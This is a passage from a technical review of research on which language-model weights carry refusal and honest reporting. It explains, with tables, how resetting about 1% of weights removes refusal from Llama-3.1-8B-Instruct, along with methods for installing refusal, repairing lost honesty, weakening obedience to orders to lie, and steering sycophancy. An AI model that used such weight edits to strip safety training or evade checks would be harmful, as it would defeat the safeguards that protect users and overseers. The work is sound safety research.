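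Matryoshka Attribution, Arora and colleagues' method, avoids the problem with zeroing by searching within Δθ. It assigns a single score s, starting at zero, to each matrix row that it may reset to its base values. For example, the weights that feed one MLP neuron's gate form one such row.

At every step, the search draws a random budget k, the number of rows that it may reset. It converts the scores into a mask with

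αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c)

where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the search chooses c so that the α values add up to k. These are the masks for a made-up model with four rows:

| Row | Score | α when k = 1 | α when k = 2 | α when k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| C | −1 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| D | −3 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The search then builds the mixed model θ_post + α ⊙ (θ_base − θ_post), which moves each row part of the way back to its base value. The mixed model answers harmful requests, and a judge model rates how helpful the answers are. The search then adjusts the scores to favour resets that raise the rating.

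A larger budget raises every α but never changes the order of the rows. The top 0.1% therefore lies inside the top 0.5%, which lies inside the top 1%. Because k varies from step to step, a single search produces a ranking for every set size.

This search has no separate utility score, but it may not need one, because the judge also gives garbled answers a low rating. Rows needed for general ability are therefore poor candidates for resetting, even if resetting them would end refusals.

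### What resetting 1% of the weights does

Arora and colleagues ran the search on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the result on two sets of harmful requests. StrongREJECT scores how useful the answers are for the harmful purpose, here from 0 to 100, and SORRY-Bench measures how often the model complies. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Model | Weights changed | StrongREJECT | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | IFEval | MMLU |
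|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | None | 2.6 | 27.1 | 81.0 | 74.7 | 69.1 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 1% | 84.0 | 99.3 | 79.5 | 71.7 | 69.5 |
| Gradient baseline | 1% | 59.5 | 95.8 | 76.5 | 47.5 | 67.8 |
| Abliteration | 27.6% | 68.6 | 96.4 | 81.5 | 76.2 | 68.6 |
| Base model | All | 52.7 | 86.2 | 4.0 | 27.5 | 67.6 |

With 1% of its weights restored to their base-model values, the assistant complied with nearly every request in SORRY-Bench. Its mathematics and general knowledge scores changed by less than the reported margins of error.

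The gradient baseline, a cruder method, also resets 1% of the weights. It chooses them by averaging gradients at random points on the path between the assistant and the base model, which is roughly equivalent to the first step of the Matryoshka search alone. Resetting these weights also ended most refusals, but the score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, fell by 27 points. For this model, the hard part seems to be finding a small set of weights that removes refusal and leaves everything else intact.

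The unmodified base model scores as less harmful than the edited assistant on StrongREJECT, although it has had no safety training. When Arora and colleagues gave it a prompt to draw out assistant-like answers, it complied with 86.2% of SORRY-Bench requests, but its answers were less useful. The edited assistant keeps what post-training taught it about writing good answers. Its StrongREJECT score of 84.0 therefore reflects both willingness to comply and skill at answering, and only the willingness comes from losing refusal.

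Part of its lead on StrongREJECT may also come from the reward, because the search used the same judge as the final test and other prompts from the same benchmark. On SORRY-Bench, which the search did not use, the lead over abliteration is 3 points, compared with 15 on StrongREJECT.

Resetting 0.1% of the weights raised compliance on SORRY-Bench to 62%, and resetting 0.5% raised it to 97% with no loss on IFEval. Resetting 1% instead of 0.5% therefore added little compliance, and it lowered instruction-following by about 3 points. These figures are upper bounds on the number of weights needed, since a better search might find a smaller set.

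One percent of this model is still about 80 million weights, roughly a ninth of one four-layer MLP block in Zong and colleagues' Llama pair. Arora and colleagues tested only one other model for refusal, the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2, and reset 2% of its weights. Its StrongREJECT score rose from 4.3 to 75.8, while its GSM8K score fell from 29.5 to 28.5.

A small share may also be normal for fine-tuning, rather than a sign that safety training is especially shallow. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned models on narrow tasks, such as answering French prompts in German or giving bad medical advice, then added only the top-ranked part of each update to the original model. Less than 1% of the update was enough to reproduce the trained behaviour. Side effects on other kinds of prompt, such as bad answers to non-medical questions, usually needed a larger share, although in some models they appeared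 together with the trained behaviour.

### Where the selected weights lie

To see where the chosen rows were, Arora and colleagues computed each component's enrichment, which is its share of the selected weights divided by its share of all the model's weights. A component with 6% of the selected weights and 2% of the model's weights has an enrichment of 3. This measure corrects for component size, which Zong and colleagues did not do when they compared MLP and attention weights.

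In the 8-billion-parameter model, enrichment was high in the second quarter of the layers (layers 8 to 15, counting from 0) and in the attention value weights. The search almost never selected the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors. The second quarter includes the block that Zong and colleagues' searches selected first.

The attention result fits less well with their emphasis on MLP weights. But value weights make up less than 2% of this model. Even if they were ten times as common among the selected weights as in the whole model, more than 80% of the selected weights would be elsewhere.

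The 1-billion-parameter model showed almost no such pattern, apart from a slight tendency to avoid early layers. Two models are too few to tell whether larger models concentrate refusal more or whether these two searches happened to turn out differently.

### A set that works need not be the only one

Arora and colleagues' result shows that a small reset is enough to remove refusal from this assistant. As defined earlier, the post-trained values of those rows are necessary for refusal, given the rest of the assistant. The result does not rule out that refusal is also stored elsewhere, or that resetting a different 1% would work too. The search was rewarded for removing refusals, which did not require finding a second set.

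The earlier two-weight example, where post-training raises the output a × b from 1 to 9, shows how this can happen. Suppose the model refuses whenever the output exceeds 5. Resetting either weight lowers the output to 3 and ends refusal. A search that may reset only one weight will return one of them, perhaps by chance, which is a correct result but omits the other. Copying either new weight alone into the base model also gives 3, which is too low to cause refusal, so a set of weights can be enough to remove a behaviour but not to install it.

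The gradient baseline suggests that resetting different small sets of weights can nearly eliminate refusal. Resetting its 1% of weights had this effect on SORRY-Bench, as did resetting the Matryoshka 1%. The two sets must differ, because the two edited models follow instructions so differently.

More direct evidence comes from Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*. They searched for refusal circuits, which are small sets of MLP matrix rows that can produce refusals while all other MLP rows are switched off. The search also required the model to comply with harmful requests once the circuit was gone. When they repeated the search from scratch at a single training checkpoint of Llama-3-8B, each run found a working circuit, but on average the circuits had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.26:

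J(A, B) = (rows in both A and B) / (rows in A or B)

An overlap of 0.26 means that two circuits of 100 rows each share about 41 rows. Two random circuits of the size that Yu and colleagues usually found would share fewer than one row in 100. So some rows seem hard to do without, while the rest are partly interchangeable. Yu and colleagues suggest that any fluent text may require the first group.

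Yu and colleagues found similar circuits even before safety training, in the base versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each contained less than 1% of the model. Switching off only the circuit raised the rate of harmful answers on a standard test from 48% to 91% in Llama, and by even more in Qwen. Switching off random sets of the same size had much less effect. Zeroing weights can therefore remove refusal even when safety training never changed them, which supports the caution about Wei and colleagues' 3%.

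All three models refused 100% of harmful requests when every MLP row outside the circuit was turned off. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search trained the circuit to produce refusals, and a network that refused every prompt would also score 100%.

Limiting later safety training to the rows of one such circuit worked better than training the whole model. Harmful answers averaged about 2.9% instead of 5.2% after supervised fine-tuning, and about 2.2% instead of 8.6% after DPO. The circuit also did better than random circuits of the same size, so it was a good place to put refusal, even though other searches would have found different circuits.

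Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, kept training a model while gradually disabling the safety neurons that a search had identified. By the end, all of those neurons were off, and training had re-established refusal in other parts of the network. The original model depended most on the identified neurons for refusal, but other parts of the network could also support it.

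### Installing selective refusal

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, instead added refusals to six models that were already assistants. Before the edit, these models answered many requests that a company might want them to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, refused 42.2% of the crime-related prompts in their test and 4.4% of the prompts seeking legal advice. Their Δθ is a new edit on top of the developer's post-training, so it can show where someone can add refusal, but not where the developer's training put it.

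Kasliwal and colleagues first looked for the MLP output channels most involved in refusing. An output channel is one of the 4,096 numbers that an MLP in this model adds to the residual stream, along with the weights that compute it. They compared runs in which the same harmful request was followed by the opening of either a refusal or a compliant answer, then used gradients to estimate how much each channel contributed to the difference in next-token predictions.

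In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, they kept the top 20% of channels, or 25,395 of 126,976. Each channel has 14,336 incoming weights, so the selection covers about 364 million weights, or 4.5% of the model. They trained two copies of the model towards opposite responses, with all other weights frozen, and added a multiple of the difference between the copies to the original model:

θ′ = θ₀ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

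Here α is a single number that sets the strength of the edit. The α used for each model and category is the one that gave the most refusals of harmful prompts while keeping over-refusal below 10%, or 15% for health and legal advice. The low over-refusal is partly a result of this choice.

The table shows the percentages of harmful and harmless prompts refused, in that order. For the "lowest-ranked" columns, Kasliwal and colleagues repeated the procedure with the lowest-scoring channels.

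| Category | Llama-3.1-8B, original | Highest-ranked channels | Lowest-ranked channels | Gemma-3-4B, original | Highest-ranked channels | Lowest-ranked channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 42.2 / 1.2 | 83.6 / 2.6 | 65.0 / 1.2 | 34.8 / 0.4 | 90.8 / 2.8 | 79.8 / 2.8 |
| Hate | 61.8 / 1.4 | 83.6 / 1.0 | 74.6 / 1.0 | 64.6 / 0.4 | 91.0 / 1.2 | 87.0 / 0.6 |
| Health | 12.2 / 1.2 | 51.4 / 10.8 | 19.0 / 0.8 | 4.6 / 0.4 | 52.2 / 9.6 | 62.6 / 26.4 |
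| Legal | 4.4 / 1.2 | 42.6 / 6.2 | 18.8 / 1.6 | 1.0 / 0.4 | 36.8 / 11.2 | 27.2 / 8.2 |
| Sexual | 8.4 / 1.2 | 63.8 / 7.2 | 46.2 / 1.8 | 8.0 / 0.4 | 74.2 / 3.2 | 70.6 / 3.2 |

Across six models and five categories, the edited models refused between 14.2% and 92.8% of the harmful prompts. They refused between 0.6% and 15.8% of the harmless ones, compared with at most 1.4% before the edit. Health and legal advice were the hardest categories, probably because a harmful request for advice can look much like a harmless one.

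The edits mostly caused only small losses in capability. In the Llama model, MMLU stayed within 1 point of the original and GSM8K within 1.2 points. IFEval fell from 73.9 to 65.4 after the edit for sexual content and to 68.9 after the edits for health and legal advice, but barely changed after those for crime and hate. In the Gemma model, GSM8K fell by up to 2.5 points and IFEval barely changed.

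The lowest-ranked channels provide the most useful control. If refusal could be installed only in the highest-ranked channels, editing the lowest-ranked ones should do almost nothing. In Llama, editing them achieved on average about half of the increase in harmful-prompt refusals. In Gemma, it achieved about 92%, although part of that came with heavy over-refusal on the health edit. Kasliwal and colleagues describe the refusal from the lowest-ranked channels as non-trivial only for crime and hate, but their figures for sexual content show large gains in both models. They also tuned the edit strength on the highest-ranked channels and reused it for the lowest-ranked ones, which probably puts the latter at a disadvantage.

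A second control allowed changes anywhere in the same family of MLP output matrices, rather than only in selected channels. For crime in Llama, the model then refused harmful prompts at a similar rate, 86.0%, but also refused 15.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 2.6% when only the selected channels were changed. For sexual content, the control matched the selected channels on harmful prompts and led to fewer refusals of harmless ones, 3.8% against 7.2%. Selecting channels can make refusal more selective, but not reliably. All these results come from a single random seed, so the smaller differences may be noise.

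The "selective refusal" edits also increased refusal outside the categories they targeted. After the edit for crime, Llama refused 100% of a set of SORRY-Bench prompts centred on legal advice, up from 65%, and 97.5% of a set centred on sexual content, up from 67.5%. The channels selected for any two categories had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.57, meaning they shared about 73% of their channels. Kasliwal and colleagues take this as evidence that refusal uses largely the same subnetwork across categories. But they drew the refusal and compliance openings from the same lists for every category, so the channels might overlap because they respond to the wording of those openings.

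In Llama, the channels that Kasliwal and colleagues selected were concentrated in layers 1 to 6 and the last layer, with few in the middle. Arora and colleagues' search of the same assistant favoured layers 8 to 15. Both results can be correct, because the first search ranked channels for adding refusals and the second ranked rows for removing them. But the lowest-ranked channels could also install a lot of refusal, so the layers Kasliwal and colleagues selected are weak evidence about where refusal was originally stored.

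## Honest reporting in the weights

Keyword searches can't detect lies, so researchers looking for the weights behind honest reporting measure one narrow behaviour at a time: declining unanswerable questions, obeying an order to lie, agreeing with a mistaken user, or contradicting a belief under pressure. They have changed each of these behaviours by editing or training weights. But they changed different weights for different behaviours, and they mostly studied assistants without comparing them to their base models. The results therefore show more about which weights can be changed to affect honesty than about where post-training put it.

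### When fine-tuning stops a model admitting ignorance

An assistant fine-tuned on questions from one field often stops admitting ignorance and starts inventing answers. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the fine-tuned model no longer recognises the questions it can't answer, or recognises them and answers anyway.

After fine-tuning on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became much less willing to decline the unanswerable questions in FalseQA, which rest on false premises (a made-up example is "In which year did Mozart move to Australia?"). The model was then trained on examples of "I don't know" answers, and its honesty score rebounded within 60 gradient steps. This fast recovery suggests that the model could still recognise such questions, although 60 steps might also be enough to teach a new habit of declining.

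Linear probes gave more direct evidence. They separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a high AUROC at every layer of the fine-tuned model. Probes trained on the original Instruct model also worked on the fine-tuned one without retraining, much as truth directions survive post-training. Shi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to express ignorance but not its ability to recognize it.

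It is less clear what the probes recognise. Nobody can answer a question with a false premise, so a probe could succeed by detecting that something is wrong with the question, rather than that the question has a good answer which this particular model never learned. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the model still encodes whether a question is flawed than that it encodes the limits of its own knowledge.

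### How neuron restoration works

Shi and colleagues then tried to repair the model without retraining it, by restoring some of its weights to their values before the fine-tune. They call each row of a weight matrix a "neuron" and choose which rows to restore in several steps.

They begin by estimating how much each neuron matters for honesty. If fine-tuning changes the weights by δ, the loss L on honesty examples changes by about

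ΔL ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L. The first-derivative term drops out because they assume that the original model had already reached a minimum. They also assume that δ is random, with the same variance in every direction. Under these assumptions, a weight's expected contribution to ΔL is proportional to its Fisher information, which they estimate with the average squared gradient:

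s = average of (∂L/∂w)²

The second assumption is doubtful because fine-tuning moves weights in systematic directions, and a LoRA update can act along only a few directions. The score is best treated as a heuristic whose usefulness has to be tested against the results.

They compute s once on 128 honesty examples and once on 128 examples of the new task, then combine the two scores into a priority:

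r = s_hon · log(s_hon / s_task)

Here are four made-up neurons:

| Neuron | s_hon | s_task | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 11.1 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| D | 6 | 12 | −4.2 |

Neuron B matters most for honesty, but it matters just as much for the task, so it ranks below C. The method keeps the top half of the neurons in each matrix as candidates.

Next it looks for the layers where fine-tuning moved those candidates furthest. For layer weights W before the fine-tune and W′ after it, with a mask M that is 1 for candidates and 0 elsewhere, the relative movement is

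d = ‖(W − W′) ⊙ M‖ / ‖W ⊙ M‖

The method resets the candidate neurons in the 40% of layers with the largest d. These are half the neurons in those layers, so this amounts to 20% of the parameters, much more than the 1% that Arora and colleagues reset to remove refusal.

The last step, compensation, adjusts the reset neurons to work with the neurons that keep their fine-tuned values, since mixing the two can shift the layer's output away from the original. Suppose a layer computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both weights were originally 1, and fine-tuning changed them to 0.4 and 1.5. Resetting only w₁ gives 1 and 1.5. If x₁ and x₂ are both about x on honesty prompts, the output is about 2.5x instead of the original 2x. Lowering w₁ to 0.5 brings it back to about 2x.

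The general formula for the adjustment comes from an old method for pruning networks:

c = (w′ₖ − wₖ) / [H⁻¹]ₖₖ · H⁻¹₍:,ₖ₎

Here k is a weight that keeps its fine-tuned value w′ₖ, and wₖ is its original value. H now measures how the layer's inputs vary together on the honesty examples. The method adds up these adjustments and applies them to the reset neurons. In the toy example, the "restored" weight ends at 0.5, closer to its fine-tuned value of 0.4 than to its original value of 1. Compensation is therefore a small amount of honesty training, computed in closed form.

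The original values that Shi and colleagues call "pre-trained" come from Instruct models, which had already been post-trained. They define the weight update as θ_fine-tuned − θ_Instruct. The repair therefore undoes part of a later fine-tune, and it can't show which weights changed when Meta first taught the model to admit ignorance.

### What the repair recovers

The first number in each cell below is F1, which combines precision and recall at declining unanswerable questions. The second is the refusal gap, the percentage of unanswerable questions declined minus the percentage of answerable ones declined. All rows start from the Llama model and the HotpotQA fine-tune. NEC contains questions about concepts that don't exist, and RefuNQ, KUQ and SelfAware are other mixtures of answerable and unanswerable questions.

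| Method | FalseQA | NEC | RefuNQ | KUQ | SelfAware | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 56.5 / 23.3 | 35.5 / 13.8 | 32.4 / 17.1 | 68.5 / 50.1 | 67.0 / 51.1 | 30.7 |
| SFT on "I don't know" examples | 68.6 / 20.9 | 68.3 / 8.9 | 71.2 / 32.5 | 80.4 / 53.8 | 64.5 / 50.8 | 27.1 |
| Same examples mixed into the fine-tune | 67.1 / 2.3 | 67.0 / 1.4 | 66.9 / 6.8 | 69.3 / 11.8 | 48.5 / 6.3 | 29.2 |
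| DPO | 69.1 / 25.8 | 69.5 / 14.4 | 72.9 / 40.2 | 81.0 / 55.1 | 64.8 / 51.6 | 29.0 |
| ORPO | 65.8 / 23.7 | 70.0 / 24.0 | 71.3 / 45.2 | 79.2 / 55.9 | 65.2 / 51.0 | 29.6 |
| Neuron restoration | 68.3 / 17.6 | 71.9 / 35.8 | 71.7 / 38.0 | 82.9 / 62.0 | 69.4 / 59.8 | 30.3 |

Restoration raised average F1 across the five benchmarks from 52.0 to 72.8, slightly above DPO's 71.5, and reduced task accuracy less than DPO did. It needed only 256 examples and about four minutes. After a fine-tune on medical questions, restoration raised average F1 from 57.2 to 73.0.

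The paper's abstract reports a recovery of 33.25% of the lost honesty but doesn't show how this figure was calculated. The comparison above omits the Instruct model before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much honesty was lost. Average F1 was 40% higher than the damaged model's in one case and 28% higher in the other, so 33.25% may be an average relative improvement rather than a share of the loss.

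F1 also overrates models that decline every question. If half the questions are unanswerable, such a model has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67. The third row of the table shows almost exactly this pattern on the first three benchmarks, where the refusal gap is close to zero.

On FalseQA, restoration raised F1 but narrowed the refusal gap. If that benchmark has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the two scores imply that the damaged model declined about 50% of the unanswerable questions and 26% of the answerable ones, while the restored model declined about 89% and 71%. A model that declines most of the questions it could answer hasn't become honest in any useful sense. But the gap widened on the other four benchmarks, so restoration did more than make the model decline indiscriminately.

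This is the same problem as over-refusal, which suggests that the two behaviours overlap. "Honesty" here means declining to answer, and none of the five benchmarks includes harmful requests. The restored neurons might be specific to admitting ignorance, or they might make the model more likely to refuse in general.

An ablation shows how much the choice of neurons matters. These are average F1 scores:

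| Neurons reset | Compensation | After HotpotQA | After medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Random | No | 54.2 | 58.7 |
| Selected | No | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Random | Yes | 65.4 | 67.4 |
| Selected | Yes | 72.8 | 73.0 |

The priority score does find useful neurons, since the selected ones do far better than random ones without compensation. But with compensation, random neurons achieve about 64% of the full gain in both cases, and Kasliwal and colleagues' lowest-ranked channels did much the same for refusal. So a modest amount of fitting can put either behaviour into many different weights.

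### A mask against orders to lie

In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a model answers a question correctly when asked plainly but gives a wrong answer when the prompt orders it to. This behaviour is closer to lying than declining to answer is, because declining involves no false statement. The researchers looked for weights to weaken so that the model would disobey such orders.

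Their method needs no gradients. They run the model on 25 simple questions with an instruction to answer falsely, and on the same questions with an instruction to answer truthfully. For every input channel of a weight matrix (one number in the vector that the matrix multiplies), they measure the average activity in the two conditions, n_F for false and n_T for true. With their default setting, the contrast is

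c = 0.27 n_F − 0.73 n_T

and each weight w in that channel gets the score |w| × c. A channel with n_F = 6 and n_T = 2 has a contrast of 0.16, while one with n_F = 5 and n_T = 2 has −0.11. The score is therefore positive only if the channel is more than about 2.7 times as active under orders to answer falsely. The method selects the 4% of weights with the highest scores in each matrix and multiplies them by 1 + α. At α = −0.5 this halves them, at −1 it deletes them, and at −1.25 it reverses their sign and leaves them at a quarter of their size.

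The main test uses items from LIARS' BENCH, a benchmark for lie detectors, in which the system prompt orders the model to deceive the user about a fact. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues first ask each model about the fact plainly to establish its belief, and drop the items it gets wrong. The honest rate is the percentage of the remaining items on which the model answers according to its belief despite the order.

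| Model | Unedited | Honest system prompt | Activation steering | Set-difference mask | Falsehood mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.0 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 75.9 | 87.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 68.4 | 81.7 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 90.8 |
| Falcon3-3B | 80.9 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 78.0 | 90.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 51.1 | 69.1 | 53.8 | 66.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.7 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 79.9 | 94.4 |

The set-difference mask is a similar but simpler method. It selects weights that rank high when the model is told to answer falsely and excludes those that also rank high when it is told to be truthful, much as Wei and colleagues separated safety weights from utility weights.

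The falsehood mask beats the alternatives on all five models, but its lead over the best one is statistically significant on only three. The OLMo result also conflicts with another in the same paper, where an honest system prompt beats the mask by 9 to 17 points on OLMo-2 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The evidence that the mask improves on the unedited model is much stronger. The improvement reached 75.5 points on Qwen2.5-32B, so the edit also works on larger models.

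The mask had substantial side effects. It lowered general-knowledge accuracy by 8.4 points in Llama, and IFEval scores by 9.8 points in Llama and 12.0 in Phi-4-mini. On four models it also reduced compliance with legitimate requests for fiction, role-play and counterfactuals by 8 to 29 points, mostly because the edited models corrected the false statements they were supposed to write.

That last effect fits the other evidence, which suggests that the selected weights help the model obey instructions to write something it otherwise wouldn't. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues built some masks from orders to lie, some from requests for a wrong answer in a story, and some from requests for an honest-looking mistake. The story and mistake masks cut lying by 22.2 and 18.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for the masks built from orders to lie. If the selected weights carried an intention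 to deceive, one would expect the opposite order. Lying prompted by an incentive rather than an order didn't change. In Llama, a mask built to stop sexist answers also made the model more honest when it was ordered to lie.

Almost all of the effect comes from the weights with positive scores, which make up between 0.1% and 0.8% of the total. Weights with near-zero scores fill most of the 4% budget, and editing them alone does almost nothing. In Llama, Phi and Qwen2.5-7B, editing only the first 13 to 16 layers achieves 95% of the gain, and in Llama, editing layer 13 alone achieves 46%. These weights act while the model reads the order, before it starts to answer.

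The exact weights selected depend on the prompts. Masks from two separate sets of 25 questions shared only 49% to 58% of their positive-score weights. The method also doesn't use Δθ, so, like Wei and colleagues' zeroing, it may alter weights that post-training did not change.

### Subtracting one fine-tune from its opposite

Contrastive weight steering drops the search for a small set altogether and edits the model along one direction in weight space. Fierro and Roger (2026), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, fine-tune one copy of a model towards a behaviour and a second copy towards its opposite, then subtract:

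w = θ₊ − θ₋

For sycophancy, they collect answers to simple questions under two system prompts, one asking for sycophantic replies and the other for the reverse. They leave the system prompts out during training, so training has to store the behaviour in the weights. Adding a multiple of w to the original model's weights makes the model more sycophantic, and subtracting one makes it less sycophantic.

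The subtraction removes whatever the two fine-tunes have in common. Suppose the positive one changes two weights by (0.5, 0.3) and the negative one by (0.5, −0.2). The shared change of 0.5, which might reflect the format of the training answers, cancels, leaving (0, 0.5). Kasliwal and colleagues used the same subtraction to install refusal, but only within selected channels. Here w can involve every matrix that the fine-tunes changed.

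Fierro and Roger compared weight steering with activation steering on sycophancy tests unlike the training questions. Weight steering controlled sycophancy better before it damaged general capabilities. The difference was clearest in the content of the answers, because activation steering tended to change the tone while the model still agreed with the user.

They also used w to repair a fine-tuned model. The model was trained on greatest common divisor problems in which the user always suggested the right answer, so it learned to trust the suggestion. It was then tested on problems where the suggestion was always wrong. Subtracting the sycophancy vector partly undid the learned agreement and preserved the improvement on the task.

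The comparison doesn't show that sycophancy is stored more in weights than in activations, because a weight edit acts in many layers and adapts to each prompt, while steering usually adds one fixed vector. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues make the same point about their own comparison with steering. When they steered several layers at once, steering still scored about 4 points below the mask on LIARS' BENCH.

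The same vectors might help developers monitor training. The cosine similarity between w and the weight change from a new fine-tune measures how closely that change points towards the behaviour. Fierro and Roger tried this with an "evil" vector on fine-tunes that cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model misbehave more widely. With a few exceptions, these fine-tunes were more similar to the vector than control fine-tunes were. Unlike behavioural tests, this check doesn't need a prompt that makes the model misbehave. But it produces a single, fairly noisy number, and a sycophancy or dishonesty vector might not work as well as the "evil" one.

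### The fingerprint of any fine-tune

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) directly measures a risk of comparing two fine-tunes. For each of five base models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, Zolfaghari trained an "honest" LoRA adapter on correct answers and a "dishonest" one on plausible wrong answers, then trained probes to tell the two variants' activations apart.

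The probes had an AUROC above 0.999 in all five models, and in four of them it reached 1.000 within the first three layers. The same procedure gave between 0.72 and 0.84 on the models before fine-tuning. Taken alone, these results would look like a strong signal of dishonesty.

Zolfaghari then trained two more adapters on random data unrelated to honesty. Probes separated these too, with an AUC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. Any two fine-tunes seem to leave distinguishable traces, so a probe can tell them apart without detecting anything about truth. The direction separating the random-data adapters had a low cosine similarity with the honesty direction, mostly below 0.05, so the honesty probe may detect something beyond these traces. It is hard to tell how much, because both probes have near-perfect AUCs.

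On paraphrased questions, the honesty direction's AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, barely above guessing. Steering the model along this direction changed the number of wrong answers only slightly and inconsistently, and at the strengths tested the model often repeated itself instead of answering. Zolfaghari draws no causal conclusion from the steering.

The objection applies less to the work of Shi and colleagues, who probe two kinds of question inside one model, so a fingerprint of the fine-tune can't separate the two kinds. Contrastive weight steering is more vulnerable to it, because w contains run-specific differences as well as the intended one. Steering with w changes behaviour, which shows that w isn't only a fingerprint. A vector made from two unrelated fine-tunes would still be a useful control.

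The adapters also don't model lying in the usual sense. Training on wrong answers teaches the model to produce them, but Zolfaghari doesn't claim that the model still believes the right ones, and therefore calls the behaviour "synthetic dishonesty".

### Attention heads shared by sycophancy and lying

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that when a model agrees with a user's mistake, it has detected the mistake and agrees anyway, rather than failing to detect it. The evidence comes from twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

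The argument begins with two rankings of attention heads. One uses prompts in which a user states a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks for confirmation. The other asks whether a statement about different trivia is true or false. Each head's score is

‖W_O(v⁺ − v⁻)‖

where v⁺ and v⁻ are the head's average outputs on the two sides of the contrast and W_O maps them into the residual stream. A high score means that the head writes something different when the claim is wrong.

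Pandey compares the top √N heads in each ranking, where N is the number of heads in the model, because two random lists of that length would share about one. In Gemma-2-2B the lists shared 13 of 15 heads, and in Phi-4, the model with the least overlap, they shared 16 of 40. Some overlap is normal for unrelated tasks. The overlap was 4 to 7 times the chance level for contrasts in sentiment and topic, compared with 12 to 25 times for tasks that involve correctness.

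Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true-or-false statements went from 69% to 70%. So these heads help the model avoid agreeing with a mistaken user, but it can judge isolated statements without them.

Results in other models are less consistent. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the shared heads lowered sycophancy by 61 points, the opposite of the effect in Gemma. Accuracy stayed at 50%, but that is chance level, so it is weak evidence that the model's knowledge survived. In two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages had no more effect than doing the same to random heads. But restoring the heads' normal outputs in a disrupted run helped, so at that size the shared heads are sufficient to shift the answer but not necessary.

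Pandey's results also seem to conflict with Ying and colleagues' finding that ordinary truth probes detect sycophantic lying poorly in chat models. The labels probably explain much of the difference. Ying and colleagues labeled whether the model had given in to the user, while Pandey's contrast depends on whether the user is wrong, regardless of the model's reply. Pandey's contrast is therefore close to another test of truth and falsehood, which makes its overlap with the true-or-false task less surprising. A model could represent the user's error clearly and still represent its own giving in quite differently.

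Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B share a base model but differ in post-training, so they offer the most useful comparison for seeing what post-training changes. Sycophancy fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one, but the number of shared heads only fell from 57 to 51 out of 72. Removing the sycophancy direction from the activations raised sycophancy by 10.5 points in the older model and 27 points in the newer one. Pandey also used DPO to reduce sycophancy in two smaller models, from 28% to 2% in one and from 52% to 28% in the other. The probes still transferred between sycophancy and lying roughly as well as they had before.

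A Qwen base model already had 7 of its top 15 heads in common, which fits the evidence that many models yield to users before post-training. Post-training probably changes how the rest of the network uses an existing signal, much as DPO bypassed GPT-2's toxic vectors without removing them. But Pandey ranks heads by their activity and doesn't compare their weights before and after training, so the weights responsible for the fall in sycophancy could be in these heads, in later MLPs, or elsewhere.

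### An honesty adapter in the attention weights

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent and test training methods for small open models. The agents' best method for reducing deception in Gemma-2-2B trained only a rank-8 LoRA adapter on the attention layers' query, key, value and output matrices, and froze the MLP weights. This might suggest that honesty under pressure is stored in the attention weights.

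It closed 82% of the headroom, which is defined for each benchmark as

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

For example, a model that improves from 0.40 to 0.88 gains 0.48 of a possible 0.60, or 80%. The total is a geometric mean over three parts of MASK, Ren and colleagues' test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

Some training examples pair a passage containing a false statement with an instruction to continue truthfully, and others use the same passage with a true statement. The model learns to correct the first and carry on from the second, so it can't succeed by contradicting everything. Other examples add pressure to a question but keep the answer the model gave without it. Still others contain harmless formatting instructions, which the model should follow.

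Earlier research had placed factual recall in the MLPs, so the agents froze those weights to preserve the model's knowledge and trained only attention. Chen and colleagues don't report an MLP-only adapter for comparison. The result shows that changing attention weights is enough to install the behaviour in this model, but not that it works better than changing other weights. Gradient descent changes whichever weights are left trainable. The result is also compatible with the small effect of attention in Zong and colleagues' refusal transplants, which moved existing weight changes instead of training new ones.

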